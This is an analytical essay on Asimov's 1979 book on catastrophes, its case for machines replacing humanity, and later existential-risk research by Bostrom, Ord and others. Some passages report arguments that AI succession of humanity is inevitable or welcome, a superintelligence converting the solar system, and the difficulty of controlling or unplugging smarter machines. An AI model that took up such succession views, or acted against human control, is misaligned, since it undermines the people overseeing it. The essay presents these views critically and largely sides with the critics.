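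3. Replacement might even be a good thing. If people go on fighting and multiplying until they destroy themselves, machines that might do better would be the only salvation. The real danger would then be that humanity perishes before its heirs are ready.

The appeal to evolution proves very little. The fact that some species have replaced others does not make the replacement good, and people who applaud the rise of mammals are not impartial, since they are mammals themselves. The example is also poor history. Most scientists now think that an asteroid impact killed off the large dinosaurs and left room for mammals to spread, which was luck rather than merit. Reptiles also never disappeared, and there are nearly twice as many species of reptiles as of mammals.

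Self-regard is not the only reason to object to being replaced. If machines replaced people by killing them, the victims would have the same complaint as any other murder victims, and that complaint is not vanity. A slow and voluntary replacement would be different, because nobody would have to die early, but Asimov does not distinguish between the two. He also never asks whether the machines would feel anything, though he could not take it for granted that a computer would enjoy its life, as he could with humanity's flesh-and-blood descendants.

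The argument from self-destruction is the most persuasive, since almost any successor seems better than none, but it works only if humanity is certain to destroy itself. In the epilogue, Asimov says that people can avoid every catastrophe now threatening them. The computers would also have to survive whatever killed the people. A nuclear war would wreck the power stations and chip factories they depended on, and no computer in 1979 could have rebuilt those.

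People still debate versions of this argument. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, makes a case similar to Asimov's appeal to evolution. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession is inevitable. He argued that no single authority runs the world and could forbid it, that researchers will find out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most power. He thinks people should be proud of this as a great step in the history of the universe and are free to regard the machines as their offspring.

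Daniel Faggella, who organized a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, sets a stricter standard for what should replace people. He would accept only what he calls a worthy successor, a machine with so much moral value of its own that one would gladly let it decide the future of life. It would need to be conscious, among other things, and he does not want companies to race ahead before anyone knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

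In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against the hope that machines that replaced us would be worthy successors. They say that developers train AI systems rather than designing them in detail, so they can't reliably choose a system's goals. A much more intelligent machine would therefore probably pursue some strange goal that requires neither people nor anything they care about. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft objects to replacing people on principle. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he says that the purpose of AI is to serve people, so even very advanced systems should stay under human control.

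The critics have the better case at present. Sutton's argument is mostly a prediction that machines will win, and someone could accept that without welcoming it. Faggella at least says what would make replacement acceptable, but his conditions include consciousness, and there is no agreed test for that in a machine, so nobody could know they had been met. Yudkowsky and Soares may be too pessimistic about training. Even so, anyone who recommends handing the world to machines needs some reason to expect that they would look after it well, and Asimov's only reason is that they could hardly do worse than humans.

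### The zebra and the bee

Asimov himself thinks computers will not replace people, because "superior intelligence" has no simple meaning. People are used to comparing lengths and weights, and they assume everything can be compared the same way. A zebra reaches a distant point sooner than a bee, so it seems faster, but the bee can fly out of a ditch that traps the zebra, or between the bars of its cage. An aeroplane can outrun a bird but cannot fly as slowly, and a helicopter can fly as slowly but not as quietly. Survival depends on many qualities, and in a crisis the winner is often the person with the most determination, stamina or money, rather than the highest IQ.

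Intelligence comes in several varieties, he continues, and a learned professor may be a child outside his subject. Mutation and natural selection shaped the brain, which works by chemical changes, to survive in a dangerous world. Engineers designed the computer, which works by electrical changes, to meet particular human needs. He thinks it would be very strange if two such different origins led to minds so alike that one was plainly superior. More probably, they would be equally intelligent on the whole but impossible to compare. He considers it sensible to keep them specialized, if necessary by using genetics to improve the brain where computers are weak. They could then achieve more as partners than either could alone.

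Several steps in this argument do not hold. Calling two minds equal on the whole already compares them. Asimov's point about survival contradicts his own supposition that the robots had tougher bodies as well as better brains. The zebra and the bee live side by side because they want different things, but when two kinds of worker compete for the same job, one can lose it without being worse at everything. A horse can step over a ditch, feed itself in a field and produce more horses, and a car can do none of these things, yet the number of horses in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

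The argument from different origins is the weakest. Different origins make it unlikely that brains and computers will be the same, but they give no reason to think that the advantages will be evenly divided or stay as they are. By Asimov's own account, computers had improved enormously in about thirty years, while the human brain has changed little in tens of thousands. One could eventually be better at everything that decides who runs the world, with the other ahead only in some harmless specialities.

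Asimov (1987), in *On the Past, Present & Future*, repeats the successor case, this time calling the attitude behind it "cynical (or, perhaps, simply rational)". He then says that the question is whether computers will replace people, not whether they should, and answers that they will not. This sidesteps the moral argument, as *A Choice of Catastrophes* had done. His new reasons are practical. He says that the brain has ten billion nerve cells (later counts put it at about 86 billion), each connected to between a hundred and a hundred thousand others, and that nobody understands how it works. An outfielder runs to where the ball will land without knowing how he does it. Asimov asks how anyone could program a computer to do what people cannot explain even to themselves, such as recognizing the letter A in a thousand different handwritings or a familiar voice over a bad telephone line.

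Computers now do both. Programmers did not have to discover how people do them, because they could give a machine huge numbers of examples and let it adjust itself until its answers were right. Asimov also wrote that people always know exactly what a computer can do and how it does it. That was true of the programs he knew, but researchers today have to study trained systems almost as biologists study brains.

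Asimov also argued that a machine with human abilities would not be worth the cost. In a lecture from about 1983, included in NASA's *The Impact of Science on Society*, he asks why anyone should build an enormously complex computer to write stories when there are plenty of unemployed writers, whom society got for nothing "by the usual process". He compares it to building a machine that walks, when people have legs for that and wheels for everything else. This argument is weaker because a company has to train a computer program only once and can then run as many copies as it has machines for, whereas every writer takes twenty years to raise.

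Some of what Asimov treated as hypothetical in 1979 has now happened. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. This is evidence against the idea that computers only do simple sums at great speed. In November a system built by the company Physical Superintelligence proved a long-open conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, who had proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

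Results like these meet part of Asimov's condition that machines arrive at new scientific generalizations. They settle questions that people had asked, which is less than coming up with an idea like natural selection, and they fall far short of the rest of his condition, that machines have every mental skill in a sturdier body. They also fit the partnership he described quite well, since people chose the problems and made sense of the answers. But in the lecture he assigned calculating and filing to computers and reserved insight, imagination and new ideas for human beings, "and only human beings", whereas machines now do some of both kinds of work.

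Asimov seems to have enjoyed making the cynical case for computers replacing people without ever quite believing it. Hayadan's *The computer and the brain according to Asimov* suggests instead that he changed his mind. The Israeli science site prints two of his essays in translation. In the earlier one, Asimov argues that a brain contains only atoms and molecules, so a computer with a complex enough arrangement of them could equal or surpass it, and that perhaps it is time for us to go. In the later one, he describes computers as tools and partners, and the Egyptian architect who distrusts the measuring rod appears again. But the 1979 book contains both positions within a few pages, as do the 1987 essay and the lecture.

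### Machines with aims of their own

The partnership also depends on the machines being willing to cooperate. Asimov does not discuss what would happen if a computer had aims of its own, or how people could control one that was cleverer than they were. The British mathematician I. J. Good had already raised the problem in 1965, when he wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Darrach (1970), an American magazine article about an early robot, reported that several computer scientists were worried about this and quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, expressing the same concern. Minsky later disputed quotations in the article, but the fear had reached ordinary readers well before Asimov's book.

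The omission is surprising because Asimov was famous for addressing the problem in his stories, where robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics: a robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless this would break the first law, and must protect itself unless this would break either of the others. He does not mention the laws in the chapter's discussion of computers. In the NASA lecture, he compares them to the hilt of a sword, which keeps the user's hand off the blade, and says that any good tool should be safe, do its job and last.

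He also describes a real accident. Industrial robots were too simple to have the laws built in, so a Japanese factory had put a fence around one, with a gate that cut off the power when opened. A mechanic jumped over the fence to save a second or two, switched the robot off by hand and then apparently knocked the switch back on with his elbow. The robot, which had not malfunctioned, went back to work and killed him. A more capable robot might have recognized the man, but the laws don't explain how a builder could make sure that it obeyed them.

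In the 1987 essay, Asimov considers computers that design better computers until the process runs out of control. He thinks progress would be slow enough for people to see the danger and "pull the plug", and he worries more that they will pull it too soon. Yet answering a question after the NASA lecture, he had said that if every computer vanished, no large industry could keep going for long, the army could not do its work, and the government could collect only the taxes people chose to send. He concluded that with computerization "it is going to be difficult to stop it at any particular level". He did not explain how people could pull the plug on something they depended on so heavily.

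## How the list was revised from 1980 to 2026

In 1981, Asimov used the book's five classes to organize *Catastrophes!*, a science fiction collection he edited with Martin Harry Greenberg and Charles G. Waugh. They chose four stories for each class. In the foreword, Asimov explains why anyone should want to be scared. He says that the stories are memorable, that "closing your eyes will not make the danger go away", and that people have a better chance of preventing a disaster if they have thought about it in advance.

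Some of the stories stray far from the book's science. In Asimov's own "The Last Trump", the archangel Gabriel ends the universe, and two dead owners of a cereal factory come back to run it but learn that nobody will ever be hungry again. C. M. Kornbluth's "Shark Ship" depicts the opposite of the overpopulation Asimov feared. A cult that hates sex and admires killing has nearly emptied the land, and a ship's captain calculates that a population of two billion would die out in thirty-two generations if each couple had one child.

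The afterword repeats the sorting from the book's epilogue and adds that every near and probable danger has human causes, so people could conceivably cure it. Over the next two decades, scientists changed what was known about several of the dangers Asimov had sorted.

### New findings about old dangers

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues reported that the layer of rock marking the end of the dinosaurs is rich in iridium, a metal that is very rare at the Earth's surface but much more common in asteroids. They concluded that a large asteroid had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. *Timeline of existential risk*, a wiki, puts the asteroid's width at about 10 kilometres and the loss at 75 percent of plant and animal species. Geologists later identified a huge crater of the right age in Mexico.

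Asimov had suggested that an exploding star and a weak magnetic field might together have killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid impact explains the extinction without that coincidence. It also showed that an impact could, at worst, destroy most species rather than just a city or a coastline. The impact does not belong in his third class, because life on Earth recovered, but a similar one today might well belong in the fourth.

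Impacts of that size are extremely rare. If one happens every 100 million years, the chance in any century is one in a million. Smaller ones are more frequent. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says bodies at least a kilometre across hit about once every 500,000 years, though he thinks it would probably take one of 3 to 10 kilometres to kill everybody.

Asimov had hoped for a watch in space for objects that might hit Earth, and one now exists, though it operates mostly from the ground. In 1994 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across, and according to the *Timeline of existential risk*, it had done so by 2011 for less than $70 million. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit around a larger one.

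In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a nuclear war could block sunlight and kill people on the far side of the world, as the dust and soot from an asteroid impact can. They called this nuclear winter. The Sun would heat smoke from burning cities, lifting it above the rain that normally washes it out, and the ground below would cool. In their main case, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C.

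The 1983 model of nuclear winter left out the heat stored in the oceans, and better models in 1986 gave much milder results. But in 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that the smoke could stay up for years. In their simulation, 150 million tonnes of smoke cooled the world by an average of 7 or 8 °C, which is more than in the last ice age. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia.

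Scientists don't seriously doubt that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the Earth, but they still disagree about how much would burn in a nuclear war and how high the smoke would rise. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter.

Through nuclear winter, a war could kill people far from any target, a danger Asimov had left out. But even Xia's estimate would leave about three billion people alive, so such a war more plausibly belongs in Asimov's fifth class than his fourth.

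The finding that most directly contradicted Asimov was that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Exploding stars of a certain type all reach nearly the same brightness, so astronomers can tell how far away one is from how faint it looks. In 1998 two teams found that distant ones were fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion. Astronomers call the cause of the acceleration dark energy, though they don't know what it is.

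Asimov was right that astronomers had missed a great deal of matter. There is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, but together they make up only about 30 percent of the density he thought would close the universe. Heat death is therefore likelier than collapse. Asimov could have been more cautious about this in 1979, since four astronomers had already argued strongly for endless expansion in a 1976 *Scientific American* article, which Ćirković lists in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. Heat death is also much further off than Asimov's trillion years, because the smallest stars can shine for longer than that. None of this affects what people should worry about, because he had set aside both endings as too distant.

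In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting calculated that the slowly brightening Sun could end complex life on Earth in 0.9 to 1.5 billion years. Asimov had expected the Earth to stay habitable until the Sun became a red giant, some seven or eight billion years from now.

### Bostrom's and Ord's lists

Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced the term existential risk. He defines it as a risk that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. He divides such risks into four groups:

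- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but people can never develop into something much more capable, which he calls posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** they do reach that stage, but only in a narrow and mostly undesirable form.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses nearly everything of value.

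Asimov's fourth class is close to what Bostrom calls a bang. His fifth class is a crunch only if the survivors never rebuild, because Bostrom does not count a collapse from which people recover as existential, however many it kills. Asimov has nothing like Bostrom's shrieks and whimpers, in which no one has to die early and technology may keep advancing. Bostrom leaves out Asimov's first class. He thinks lasting until the universe runs down may be the best ending humanity can hope for.

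Bostrom also names a danger that Asimov had barely considered, a disease made on purpose. The biologist Joshua Lederberg warned in 1969 that biological warfare could lead to human extinction, so the idea was available to Asimov. Bostrom's example is an Australian experiment with mousepox. The researchers wanted to make mice infertile, but their altered virus killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones, and they published the work openly. Mousepox doesn't affect people, but Bostrom worried that a similar change might make smallpox deadlier.

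In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article accompanying a podcast, reprints them.

| Danger | Asimov's view in 1979 | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts, eruptions and exploding stars | Improbable, distant or local | 1 in 10,000 |
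| Natural pandemics | No catastrophe while modern medicine survives | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | A real danger that sane leaders can avoid | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | Dangerous if the warming runs away | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | An accident is unlikely | 1 in 30 |
| AI | Computers will probably be partners | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers, including some not shown | People can avoid those now threatening them | 1 in 6 |

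AI and engineered pandemics, two of the dangers that worried Asimov least, make up about four fifths of Ord's total. Ord does not list overpopulation separately, though it worried Asimov most in the essay.

The estimate for natural dangers has the most evidence behind it. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping it out each century, it would have had about a 5 percent chance of lasting this long (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 74 percent. Bostrom points out that only survivors can make this kind of argument, which weakens it. We have no comparable record of survival for AI or engineered diseases, so those figures are informed guesses.

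Ord's nuclear figure is the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's future, not the chance that one occurs. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, cite a 2013 estimate that the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 were 61 percent, which is about 1.4 percent a year, or roughly three chances in four over a century. That estimate is consistent with Ord's if only about one nuclear war in 750 would permanently ruin humanity's future.

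Later forecasts are mostly lower than Ord's. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 6 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For engineered diseases, the specialists said 1 percent and the superforecasters 0.01 percent. Both groups considered AI the greatest danger. The question was narrower than Ord's, which also covered outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship.

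In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5 percent that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. They had not seen the AI systems of 2026, so their estimates are somewhat out of date. Informed people's estimates of the risk from engineered diseases also differ by a factor of a hundred, a good reason not to put much trust in any single number.

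### Small chances of large losses

Asimov begins by setting aside whatever is extremely improbable. Later writers usually multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do, so, as the risk researcher Seth Baum (2009) explains, even an improbable catastrophe can be a substantial risk.

At Bostrom's rate, the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth is 1 in 5,000 per century. If such an impact killed a quarter of the world's eight billion people, mostly through failed harvests, the expected loss would be 2 billion ÷ 5,000, or 400,000 deaths per century. An equally improbable disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million would have an expected loss of only 200 deaths, so it would make sense to spend far more on preventing the asteroid impact. NASA's $70 million survey cost less than $200 per expected death, not counting the cost of deflecting any asteroid it found on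 course to hit us.

The expected loss from extinction is much larger if it includes people who have not been born. A one in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, counting only people alive now. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion new people in each century, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Bostrom says the size of this increase depends on how much weight one gives to the future, and he thinks an existential risk of even 1 percent would deserve very serious attention.

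There are two good objections to this. Some people deny that never being born harms anyone. Others say that with stakes this large, almost any invented danger can seem urgent, since nobody can show that its probability is exactly zero. The second objection applies to Bostrom's list of bangs. He ranks engineered disease below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and that somebody will switch it off. He also sets some dangers aside as too improbable, including supervolcanoes and exploding stars, much as Asimov did.

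Multiplying a catastrophe's probability by the harm it would do is the better method when the probability is based on evidence, as it is for asteroids. When someone has made up the probability, Asimov's rule of ignoring very improbable events is sensible because it helps protect people from being talked into anything.

### Whether machines would count as survivors

Asimov classed the replacement of humanity by computers as a catastrophe of the fourth class, though he argued that people should perhaps welcome it. Under Bostrom's definition, it might not be an existential catastrophe if the machines flourished after replacing us. Machines built on Earth would count as intelligent life originating there, at least if one is willing to call them alive.

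Bostrom still considers AI a threat. In one of his examples, a superintelligent machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He lists this under bangs, which is odd, because the machine survives and is an intelligence from Earth. It fits his definition better as a loss of potential, since a solar system full of calculation might contain nothing of value. Ord's definition refers to humanity's long-term potential, but he says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create.

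Asimov's classification depends only on whether human beings survive, while Bostrom's and Ord's depend on what sort of successors humans have. The later definitions come closer to what matters in the successor argument, but they are harder to apply. Anyone can tell whether there are people left, but two observers might disagree about whether the same machine civilization was a catastrophe.

### Whether the book was first

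According to Beard and Bronson, nobody before Asimov had written a whole non-fiction book that sorted and examined existential catastrophes of every kind. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) make the broader claim that Asimov's book was the first book-length non-fiction treatment of such catastrophes. SJ Beard co-wrote both, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

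The broader claim is wrong. Both histories mention two American books of 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, as early studies of how civilization might collapse, though these dealt mainly with soil, pollution and population. Gordon Rattray Taylor's *The Doomsday Book* (1970) was also mainly about environmental damage. A closer precedent is *The End of the World* (1930), in which the English writer Geoffrey Dennis considered various ways the world might end. But Dennis wrote before nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and electronic computers, so he could not have covered the range Asimov did.

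Asimov's book may well be the first to put the death of the universe, asteroids, disease, nuclear war and intelligent machines into one classification, but the idea of human extinction is much older. According to Hear This Idea's summary of his work, the historian Thomas Moynihan traces the idea to the Enlightenment, when fossils showed that species could disappear and mathematicians learned to reason about events that had never happened. He distinguishes it from religious stories of the end of the world, which give the ending a purpose and usually have some kind of life continue afterwards.

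Asimov's book came first but was not influential among the people who founded the field. Bostrom does not cite it in 2002 and refers readers instead to *The End of the World* (1996) by the philosopher John Leslie. Milan Ćirković, who later edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) with Bostrom, also omits it from his list of popular books on the far future of the universe. *Literature on GCR*, a long reading list on the website for their book, has no entry for Asimov, and its oldest general survey is Leslie's. Baum's account of the recent literature also begins with Leslie.

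Some of the field's founders may have read the book without citing it. Academics often leave popular science out of their references, and many of the founders were the right age to have read Asimov when they were young. Beard and Torres say that science fiction strongly influenced many scholars personally in the field, which they date to the early 2000s. But even if those scholars loved Asimov's novels, that isn't evidence that they had read this book, let alone borrowed from it.

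Researchers now mention Asimov's book as part of their field's history. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2024) list it with atomic scientists' warnings and the marches against nuclear weapons as one of the things that helped people realize humanity could go extinct. They also found that publications in the field rose from about ten a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, so most of this research appeared at least thirty years after the book.
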